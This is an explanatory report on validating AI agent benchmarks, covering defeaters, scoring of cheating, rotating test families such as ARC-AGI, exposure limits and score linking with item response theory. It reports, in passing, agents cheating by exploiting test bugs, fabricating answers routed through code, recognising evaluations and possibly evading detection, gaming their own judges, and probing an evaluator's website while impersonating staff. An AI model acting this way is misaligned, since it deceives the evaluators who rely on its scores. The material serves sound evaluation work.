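On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. On version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, 76 of 180 did. Another 68 of the Terminal-Bench passes failed the fourth check, but an agent can fail that check and still have some ability at the task, for example if it passes in three runs out of five. A team that averages several runs already accounts for this variation.

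The second check matters more for comparing agents, because it can disqualify more of one agent's passes than another's. On Agents' Last Exam, 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes had no traceable computation behind them, compared with one of Claude Opus 5's 22. If GPT-5.6 Sol led on a test like this, removing such passes could eliminate its lead.

Sediqin and colleagues also ran a positive control on this check by planting the correct answer in runs that the check had cleared. The check flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the answer, but only 2 of the 45 in which executed code had written the answer. A run that passes the check could therefore still contain an answer that the agent fabricated and passed through code.

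### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock used the word "defeater" for a reason to give up a conclusion that the evidence had seemed to support. A rebutting defeater contradicts the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true. If an object looks red but a reliable witness reports that it's white, the report rebuts the belief that it's red. If the observer instead learns that a red lamp is shining on it, the object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

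If the coding team's candidate fixes fewer bugs than the incumbent in live work, that rebuts the claim that it's better, and the team should keep the incumbent. The claim is undercut instead if a do-nothing agent passes many of the test's items, and the team then needs better evidence before it decides.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) gives an example of an undercutting defeater. MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated health records. When an agent tries to change a record, the harness checks the request's format and reports success without changing the record. The scorer then grades the request. The benchmark's designers documented this as a deliberate simplification. A high score is still evidence that an agent can write a correct request, but not that it can update a patient's record and notice when the update fails.

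A self-improving system can keep accepting changes that a later test shows were not improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a model whose own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while its accuracy on hidden answers stayed the same. They also describe a robot whose revised skills kept passing their tests although it never completed the target task. These findings rebut the claim of improvement and undercut any other claim that relies on the same judge or tests. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement they examined, 60% reported results on tasks not used to select changes.

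Engineers already look for defeaters when they write assurance cases, which are structured arguments like the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the writer lists reasons to doubt each claim, piece of evidence and inference, then tries to eliminate them. The writer reports confidence as the fraction of doubts eliminated, such as eight out of ten. That isn't a probability of 80%, because the two remaining doubts may be the most serious, and splitting one easily eliminated doubt into three would raise the fraction.

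Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, puts less weight on counting doubts. The writer must argue that no remaining doubt would change the decision, and must record and justify any doubts they accept. This suits a promotion claim better, because a team can rarely eliminate every doubt but can often show that a remaining one is too small to matter.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

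In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't eliminate one defeater, the model's cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the estimated time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts.

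| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a horizon if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes treats finding a flaw in the test as doing the work, and gives a result far beyond the range the tasks can measure.

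The lowest limit in the table is 5 hours, so the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of at least a few hours holds however METR scores the cheating, but the claim that its horizon is below 100 hours depends on the scoring. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

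The coding team can score its own comparison in the same three ways. The candidate alone solved 14 items and the incumbent alone solved four. Suppose the team finds in the logs that the candidate cheated on three of those 14 items and on two others that the incumbent solved without cheating.

| Candidate's cheating counted as | Split | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the agents are equally good |
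|---|---|---|
| Successes | 14 to 4 | 3% |
| Missing data | 11 to 4 | 12% |
| Failures | 11 to 6 | 33% |

The claim that the candidate is better depends on accepting its cheating, so the team shouldn't promote it on this evidence.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that storing results for reuse is normally good programming practice, but can invalidate a speed test if the agent reuses results from the warm-up. Evaluators should list the permitted resources and methods before the test starts. Otherwise they may judge a borderline run by whether they like the result.

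### When a system recognises the test

A system that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This is an undercutting defeater, because the score may be accurate for the test and still be a poor guide to the system's behaviour elsewhere. The problem is most serious for rule-out claims, because a model might look safer than it is if recognising the test led it to hide a dangerous skill or behave well.

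METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not report how often this occurred. It also warned that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be a bad sign, because the models may have learned to evade detection.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) say that claims about evaluation awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. Without these details, "The model recognised 15% of tests" could mean that the model said in 15% of runs that it was being tested, or that it identified 15% of tests when the evaluator asked.

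How often a model recognises a test also doesn't show whether it behaves differently when it does. Suppose a model mentions being tested in 30 of 200 runs and misbehaves in none of those 30, but misbehaves in 17 of the other 170. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 10% in both groups, the chance of no misbehaviour in the 30 runs would be only about 4%. The difference suggests recognition affects its behaviour, but the tests it recognised may have given it less reason to misbehave.

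An evaluator can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running each item twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the model behaves better in the obvious version, the evaluator shouldn't use its good behaviour there as evidence about ordinary use. If there's no difference, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, so the evaluator should also check its behaviour in real use where this is safe.

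### A register for one claim

A register divides the search for defeaters into specific jobs. Suppose the coding team has a new test of 500 tasks and wants to claim that agent 5.2 fixes more of the company's bugs than agent 4.8. The team's register might look like this.

| Defeater | Test | Owner | Consequence if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutting: the scorer passes agents that do no work | Run a do-nothing agent on every item | Harness engineer | Remove the items it passes and repeat the comparison |
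| Undercutting: the scorer rejects correct fixes | Run the reference fix and one alternative fix for each item | Author of the test | Repair the scorer and rerun both agents |
| Undercutting: the procedure favours newcomers | Enter 20 copies of agent 4.8 as candidates | Keeper of the use log | Withdraw the result if four or more copies win |
| Undercutting: agent 5.2 cheated | Read the logs of every item that it passed | Engineer who didn't build agent 5.2 | Reject the claim unless it holds with those passes counted as failures |
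| Undercutting: agent 5.2 behaves differently when it recognises a test | Run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test | Security engineer | Require a person to review every change it makes |
| Rebutting: agent 5.2 fixes fewer real bugs | Assign new bugs to the two agents at random for two weeks | Team leader | Keep agent 4.8 |

The team should agree on the consequences before anyone runs the tests, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Each owner should also have a deadline, and a defeater that nobody has tested by then should count as open.

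One objection is that the list can never be complete. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* gives evidence for this. It reviews the published checklists of three earlier methods for auditing benchmarks, and none of their 27 combined categories covers the fault in MedAgentBench, where the harness reports a change that never happened. An auditor using those methods might still have noticed it. Sediqin and colleagues found that between a third and a half of the tasks they flagged were each caught by only one of their four checks, which suggests that a fifth check might have caught more.

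A team can roughly estimate how many defeaters it has missed by having two people list them separately. If one person lists ten, the other lists eight, and five appear on both lists, they have found 13 between them. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same calculation gives a total of 10 × 8 ÷ 5 = 16, so about three defeaters are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because people on the same team tend to think of the same defeaters and overlook the same ones.

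## Writing and rotating new challenges

The coding team can no longer use its old test to approve candidates, so it needs new tasks. It can put new values into an old template, collect new items of a familiar form, or build a new challenge family. Larger changes take more effort but leave fewer ways for a system to score well without being better at coding.

| What changes | Example for the coding team | What this defeats | What can still inflate a score |
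|---|---|---|---|
| Values in an old template | The same planted bug with other names and numbers | Memorised answers | A learned method for the template |
| Items in an old family | Bugs that the company fixed last month | Memorised items, including their details | Training on thousands of similar items |
| The family | Finding out from its logs why a service is slow | Methods that work on only one family | Practice on the new family, once developers know of it |

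Only a new family of challenges tests transfer, meaning whether an ability carries over to a form of work the system hasn't practised. A team needs to test transfer if it claims that its agent is better at software work in general, but not if it claims only that the agent is better at a familiar type of bug.

### New values in an old template

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates that kept the original story and solution steps but let a program fill in the names and numbers. Each template produced 50 questions, which gave 50 versions of essentially the same test. Scores varied between versions, and most models did worse on the new versions than on the original questions. This suggests that those models had partly memorised the originals, though some of the new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder.

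*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) applied the method to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points lower on the variants. The models tested date from 2024, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current ones, but the method is easy to repeat on any new model.

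Versions of one question, like other items from a single family, provide less evidence than the same number of independent items. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 items, with 50 versions of each question. If results on versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, those items provide about as much evidence as 5,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5), or 196, independent items. A developer can also use the same templates to generate unlimited training exercises, and changing the values in a template offers no protection against a model that has learned to solve it.

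### New items in an old family

Contests, newspapers and software projects produce new problems all the time, and most have a date. A benchmark that collects them as they appear gives evaluators a steady supply of items newer than a model's training cutoff.

LiveBench, which White and colleagues launched in 2024, draws on recent mathematics contests, news articles and research papers. Its designers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, and so the whole test in about six months. LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues (2024), collects problems from programming contests. Its designers found that DeepSeek's models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier problems had leaked into the models' training data. SWE-rebench, by Badertdinov and colleagues (2025), automatically collects real bugs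 from code repositories. It gathered more than 21,000 tasks, and its leaderboard flags results on tasks older than the model.

Refresh schedules can slip. More than four months separated LiveBench's releases of November 2024 and April 2025, and the sixth release of LiveCodeBench contains no problem later than April 2025. Before relying on a "live" benchmark, a user should therefore check the date of its newest items and count only those newer than the model's training cutoff. If a benchmark adds 50 items a month and the cutoff was four months ago, only 200 items are clean, even if the benchmark contains thousands. A score of 50% on 200 items has a margin of error of about 7 points.

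The coding team can do the same with its own repositories. Each bug the company's engineers fix gives the team a new item, with a reference solution and often a test. The candidate's model can't have trained on a private fix from last week unless someone has sent the code to the model's developer.

Another way to collect items is to have people try to write examples that a model gets wrong but other people get right. Annotators do this on Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021. Once the model has improved, they start another round against the new version. This keeps the items difficult and can uncover weaknesses that the designers hadn't thought of.

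Items written to make one model fail can't fairly compare that model with another. Suppose the incumbent and candidate agents each fail to fix 20% of bugs, and each can fix half of the bugs the other can't. On a test built from the bugs the incumbent can't fix, the incumbent will score about 0% and the candidate about 50%, although the two are equally good. The team should therefore choose comparison items without looking at either agent's results, and use adversarial items for debugging.

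### What makes a family new

The usual reasoning benchmark set short, text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts did better than AI. Epoch AI considers that combination obsolete and recommends that new families of challenges drop at least one of those features. The coding team could move from bugs that take an hour to projects that take a week, or give agents work that a person has to judge.

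If a benchmark doesn't need tasks that humans do better than models, it can use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved math research problems. No answer can leak because none exists yet. The method works only where a solution is much easier to check than to find, such as when the task is to construct an object whose properties a program can verify. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may have seen it in training, so the problem is no longer a clean test for them.

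A single solved problem can strongly support a rule-in claim. But if neither of two agents solves anything, you can't tell from the test which is better, so it would rarely help with a routine promotion. The coding team may have unsolved problems of its own, such as a bug that has been open for two years and has a failing test that will pass once the bug is fixed.

A company's ordinary work can also serve as a new family of challenges. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its general capabilities index.

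It can be hard to tell whether two sets of tasks belong to different families. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a benchmark made of small games, gives a practical test. The designers wrote a program to solve each game, then checked whether a single program, at most half as long as two of these combined, could solve both games. For example, if two games each take a 300-line program and one 300-line program solves both, the games are probably too alike.

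For tasks that no short program can solve, the team could tune an agent on one set and measure how much it improves on the other. If the agent improves equally on both, the sets are effectively one family for promotion purposes.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series provides the best available evidence on whether changing the family of tasks works, because its designers have done so in response to rapidly improving AI systems. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and official scores come from private tasks.

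The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% on the private tasks, and the best contest entry of 2024 scored 53.5%. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, announced ARC-AGI-2. It kept the same format but required more steps of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026 and changed the format. A system now plays a game without instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting.

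| Version | Form | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | About 20% (2020) | Over 90% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | 0.50% (at launch) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The ARC-AGI-2 figures come from the May 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced that version, and from ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports 99.9% for a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

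The ARC Prize Foundation thinks that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 became less useful as tests partly because developers could train models on imitation tasks. A developer can ask a model to invent tasks in the ARC style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the invented tasks cover the range of possible tasks so densely that a private task is no longer very new to the model, even if nobody has leaked it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning contest entry on ARC-AGI-2, which scored 24%, also made heavy use of synthetic tasks.

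The evidence that commercial models did this is thinner. In its reasoning on one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colours that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had clearly learned the format well, but it could have picked up the colours from public discussion of ARC, and the example doesn't show how much this learning contributed to its score.

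Results from a small model show more clearly that specialised training can transfer poorly. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks but about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for everyone, so failure to transfer explains only part of the drop. But a team that saw only the first score might have thought the small model was comparable to much larger ones.

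GPT-5.6 Sol provides the clearest comparison between families. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that it scored above 90% on both sets of the older grid puzzles and 7.8% on the newer games. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because ARC-AGI-3 divides the human baseline number of actions by the number the system takes, then squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

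Squaring could also make later progress look faster than it was. If a system completed every level, halving its actions could quadruple its score. But ARC Prize observed that once the best models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people. The rise to 62.7% therefore probably came mostly from models understanding more games.

### Public games and sealed games

ARC-AGI-3 also has a much smaller share of public tasks than ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are deliberately harder and use mostly different mechanics. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for the foundation's contest.

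Scores on the public games soon became uninformative. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 99% and 95.35% on these games with a specially designed harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system at 100%. The developers reported these scores themselves. The best verified score on the private games was then 7.78%, but the harness may account for most of that difference. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the private ones, which is a fairer comparison of the two sets. According to ARC Prize (2026), one contest entrant also found that checks on the public games didn't reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

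Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Neither game is among the three that the foundation names, so the example may only show that a harness transfers to some games and not others. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* instead presents it as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

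### How long a new family lasts

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in 162 days. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet had said in the spring that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress but did not claim that the model was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

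Developers may also have trained on imitation games once they knew the format. The foundation's policy is to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, "to the extent possible", but an outside tester can't see what is in a developer's training data. GPT-6 Astra's success on private games that differ from the public ones is evidence against simple memorisation, but it doesn't rule out broad training on games of this kind. A family of tasks tests transfer best before developers have had time to train on it, and for a famous benchmark that period may now be a few months.

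Making a benchmark very hard at launch doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful for longer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends launching a new benchmark when leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on it. ARC-AGI-3 met that standard, but scores under one harness still approached the ceiling within six months.

The recommendation also suits public benchmarks better than promotion tests. If the coding team's two agents each solve 2% of 500 tasks, that is about ten each, so their results can differ on at most about 20. The team would learn more from tasks that both agents solve only some of the time.

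The ARC-AGI series will probably change form again. ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) already describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. The coding team's own challenge families may last longer than ARC's, because outside developers don't know them and have no reason to train for them.

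### Sealed pools and exposure limits

A sealed pool is a stock of items that only the evaluator holds. Secrecy makes leakage less likely, though it may not delay saturation. It is rarely complete, because to test a commercial model the evaluator must send the items to the company that runs it. Chollet and colleagues call one of ARC-AGI-2's sets "semi-private" for this reason, and keep another set of 120 tasks for final contest scoring.

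Agents may also search for the test items. Epoch AI reported three incidents from October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data, but a team should still keep its sealed pool on a machine that the agents under test can't reach.

Educational testers have long had to limit how often people see each question. A computerised adaptive test chooses questions to suit a person's earlier answers, and without a limit it would give a few especially informative questions to nearly everyone. Test-takers could then pass those questions on. Sympson and Hetter devised the standard remedy in 1985. The tester sets a maximum exposure rate r, the largest share of test-takers who may see any item, and runs simulations to find the share S for whom the program would select each item. When the program selects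 an item, it then presents it with probability

k = 1 if S ≤ r, or k = r ÷ S if S > r.

If the limit is 20% and the program would select an item for half of all test-takers, k is 0.4, so only 20% see the item. The rest of that half get the next most suitable item. The program then selects other items more often, so the tester repeats the simulation and adjusts k until every item is within or very near the limit.

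An ordinary benchmark has an exposure rate of 100%, since every candidate attempts every item. The coding team could lower the rate to 20% by drawing 500 items at random from a pool of 2,500 for each decision. But this would not limit the total number of times the team uses an item. After ten decisions, the team would have used 89% of the pool at least once, and only about 13% of the items in the tenth draw would be new. If the team instead split the pool into five blocks of 500 and used each for two decisions, five of the ten decisions would rest entirely on unseen items. A promotion test therefore needs a cap on how many times the team uses each item.

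### A rotation schedule

The coding team could apply such a cap as follows:

1. Run the negative and positive controls on every new item. Set aside one whole challenge family for the final decision.
2. Divide the remaining items at random into blocks with the same mix of families, and give them to someone who isn't building candidates.
3. For each promotion decision, run the candidate and the incumbent on every item in the current block. Tell the developers only whether the candidate passed.
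4. Close the block after a fixed number of decisions, or as soon as anyone building candidates sees an item or a score.
5. Publish the closed block with its results and open the next one. Begin writing a replacement while at least one unused block remains.
6. Before the new agent goes into use across the company, run it and the incumbent on the reserved family. Then move that family into the development set and reserve another.

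Publishing a spent block lets other people find wrong answers and faulty scorers, gives developers realistic practice tasks, and removes the temptation to reuse the block. If the tasks contain confidential code, the team can publish them inside the company. The next block may be easier or harder than the last, so to compare two agents, the team must run both on the same block rather than compare this month's score with last month's.

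The team must also choose how many blocks to make. Suppose it has 2,000 items outside the reserved family and expects to make 12 decisions, each on one candidate. If three decisions share a block, counting possible histories as REUSE does gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 comparisons to allow for, because each decision can go two ways. The table is for agents that differ on 10% of items and a team that permits a 5% chance of any false promotion across all 12 decisions.

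| Blocks | Decisions per block | Comparisons to allow for in total | Approximate gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2,000 items | 12 | 4,095 | 3.6 points |
| Four of 500 items | 3 | 28 | 5.3 points |
| Twelve of about 167 items | 1 | 12 | 8.5 points |

The undivided pool detects the smallest gains, even after the much larger correction. Small blocks are fresh, but they contain too few items to match it. The calculation covers only what developers learn from the decisions, however, and assumes that nobody leaks an item. With an undivided pool, the team sends all 2,000 items to an outside company at the first decision, and one mishandled log file could spoil all of them, rather than the 500 it would spoil if the pool were divided into four blocks. A team that runs its models on its own machines can reasonably keep a single block, but a team that uses a commercial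 model should divide the pool into a few large blocks.

The reserved family will usually be too small to prove a modest improvement. If it has 200 tasks and both agents solve the same number but get different results on 20, the team could conclude only that the candidate is at most about 4.4 points worse on this family. A clear loss would be a reason to limit the promotion to the kinds of work in the main pool. Even a clear win would apply to only one new family, and the candidate might do worse on the next.

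### Cost and quality

New items can be expensive. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a conference talk in which a speaker named Heiner gave a hypothetical estimate of the cost of coding tasks that software engineers write from scratch. At 60 hours per task and $500,000 per engineer-year, 1,000 tasks would cost $15 million, or $15,000 each. A block of 500 would cost $7.5 million, which few teams could justify. The coding team can avoid most of this cost by using bugs that its engineers have already fixed, and spend its money on checking the tasks.

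Checking with people may cost less than running the agents. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed, so ten testers would cost between $128 and $178 per game. GPT-6 Astra's run on the 55 games for testing commercial models cost $26,098 at its highest-scoring setting on the standard harness, or about $475 per game. If each of the coding team's 12 decisions required two such runs, the schedule would cost about $626,000 in model use alone.

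Quality tends to fall as a team keeps producing items. The team will probably use the clearest bug reports first, and later blocks may contain vague reports or tests that reject correct fixes. In ARC-AGI-3, at least two of ten people had to solve each game on their first attempt. Apart from the easy opening levels, its levels were also meant to be hard enough that a program pressing buttons at random would win no more than once in 10,000 tries.

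The coding team could have two engineers attempt a random sample of tasks from each new block, using only what the agent will see. This check can catch a bad block, but even if the engineers find no faults in 30 tasks, the true fault rate could still be nearly 10%.

Having a language model write the tasks is cheaper, but the model may leave out the kinds of task it handles badly. It may also discard a good task because it can't solve the task and so can't confirm the answer. The loop that developers can use to produce imitation ARC tasks filters them in the same way. An agent built on the same model, or on one trained from its output, would then face a test that doesn't cover its weaknesses.

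This can reverse a comparison. Suppose that 20% of the company's bugs involve timing faults, which the generator never writes. Agent A, which uses the same model as the generator, fixes 90% of the other bugs and none of the timing faults. Agent B fixes 80% of both kinds. A leads by 90% to 80% on the generated test, but B leads by 80% to 72% on the company's real bugs. Generating more items would make the team more confident in the wrong agent, because the new items would also lack timing faults.

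Using a generator from a different developer helps only if its blind spots are different. It is safer to include a sample of recent real bugs, chosen without a model's help, in every block and to report results for the generated and real bugs separately. If the agents rank differently on the two sets, the team should investigate why before promoting either agent, and give more weight to the real bugs if the sample is large enough.

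## Keeping scores comparable when the test changes

Rotating the test gives the coding team fresh evidence for each decision, but scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. If the agent in use scored 74% on the March version and its successor scores 67% on the June version, the successor may be weaker or the June items may be harder. The rotation schedule avoids this problem by having both agents attempt the same items, but this is impossible if the company that sells the older agent's model has withdrawn it. Some claims also rest on a fixed standard. For example, a manager who let agents merge their own changes if they scored 70% in March needs to know which June score is equally hard to reach.

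When a test changes, testers keep scores comparable by linking the two versions, which means putting their scores on one scale. To be linked, the versions must share either some items or some test-takers.

### Anchor items

Anchor items appear in both versions of the test. Suppose 100 of the 500 June items also appeared in March, when the old agent solved 74% of them. The successor solves 79% of these anchors and 64% of the 400 new items, for a total of 67%. Its total is 7 points lower than the old agent's, but it scored 5 points higher on the anchors.

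A hundred anchors provide limited evidence. The successor might solve ten that the old agent failed and fail five that the old agent solved, but two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. The team also needs the old agent's result on each anchor. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results item by item, because outsiders can't use total scores to check how individual items behave.

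### Frozen panels

A frozen panel is a fixed group of older models that the team reruns on every new version of the test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calls this kind of design common-person linking, because the same test-takers answer every set of items. The method suits AI better than schools because pupils learn between exams and a stored model doesn't. The team should keep the panel on its own machines, since a commercial model can change or disappear, and should use the same harness for every run.

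Suppose the June version has no anchors, and the panel's average falls from 60% in March to 51% in June. The panel hasn't changed, so the team concludes that the June items are 9 points harder. By that estimate, the old agent would have scored 65% in June, so the successor's 67% appears to be a 2-point gain.

Now suppose the March items came from old public bug fixes that the panel's models had seen in training, while the June items came from the company's private code. Suppose also that 4 of the 9 points the panel lost were due to memorised answers no longer helping, and only 5 to the June items being harder. If neither the old agent nor its successor had memorised the March items, the old agent would have scored 69% in June, and the successor's apparent gain is a loss.

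| Panel's fall due to memorised March items | Fall due to harder June items | Old agent's expected June score | Successor's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9 points | 65% | +2 points |
| 2 points | 7 points | 67% | 0 |
| 4 points | 5 points | 69% | −2 points |

If memorisation had also raised the old agent's March score by 4 points, the two errors would cancel and the gain of 2 would be correct. The link therefore fails when memorisation raised the panel's scores and the old agent's score by different amounts.

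The team can check for this by grouping the models in the panel according to when their training data ended. If scores fall by 5 points for models trained before the March items became public and by 13 points for the others, the 5-point fall is the better estimate of the change in difficulty.

Even without memorisation, a gain of 2 points is weak evidence. The difference between an agent's result and the panel's average varies from item to item. If that difference has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, then with 500 items in each version, the gain has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The size of the gain also depends on measuring the change in difficulty in points. If the change is measured in odds instead, as in the estimate of a leak's size, the old agent's expected June score is 66.4% and the gain shrinks to 0.6 points before any allowance for memorisation.

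### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. Its two-parameter logistic form, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies to AI agents, is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where P is the chance that a system solves an item. The system's ability is θ, and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a system solves it half the time. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. When ability is one unit above difficulty, P is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2.

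The anchors let the team put new items on the old scale. The successor solved 79% of the anchors and 64% of the new items. Assuming for simplicity that a is 1 and that items within each group are equally difficult, the new items are 0.75 units harder than the anchors. The old agent solved 74% of the anchors, so the formula predicts that it would have solved about 57% of the new items, 7 percentage points fewer than the successor.

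IRT also shows how much each item contributes to an estimate of ability, a quantity called Fisher information. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) gives the formula for a longer version of the model, which allows for guessing and for items that even the best systems sometimes miss. In the two-parameter version, Fisher information is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that the system solves it. An item that a system solves half the time provides almost nine times as much information as an equally discriminating item that it solves 97% of the time, so a saturated item makes a poor anchor.

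Estimating a separate difficulty and discrimination for every item requires many test-takers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* used between 3,467 and 4,680 models for each of its benchmarks. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) points out that AI evaluators more often have tens of thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of models, and that item response theory (IRT) based only on whether each answer is right or wrong becomes unstable with so few models. It addresses this by using the specific wrong option each model chose, which works only for multiple-choice tests.

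The coding team could use the Rasch model, a simpler version that gives every item the same discrimination. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses it to build anchor sets, keeping an item only if at least one model on the reference panel solves it between 20% and 80% of the time. When a new model is much stronger or weaker than the panel, few anchors are near its level, so the estimate of its ability becomes imprecise. The method then generates new items at that level and adds them to the scale.

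IRT is most useful when systems have attempted different items. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that simple averages can rank systems badly when many results are missing and items vary widely in difficulty. A system that happened to be given the easy items has a higher average. The finding still needs to be confirmed on real results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

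The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) replaced the chance of solving an item with a model's score on a benchmark, and gave each benchmark one difficulty and one slope. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

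Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, their scores on B help to place A and C on the same scale.

The slope matters because the same improvement in a model can raise its scores on two benchmarks by very different amounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

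Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has also replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one that gives a range for every other model's capability. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

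The index summarizes a model's capability in one number, which works fairly well on average. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A coding team that relied on the index could therefore reject the better coding model. Because the index uses benchmark averages instead of individual items, it also depends on how designers package their tests. A benchmark split into two similar halves would count about twice.

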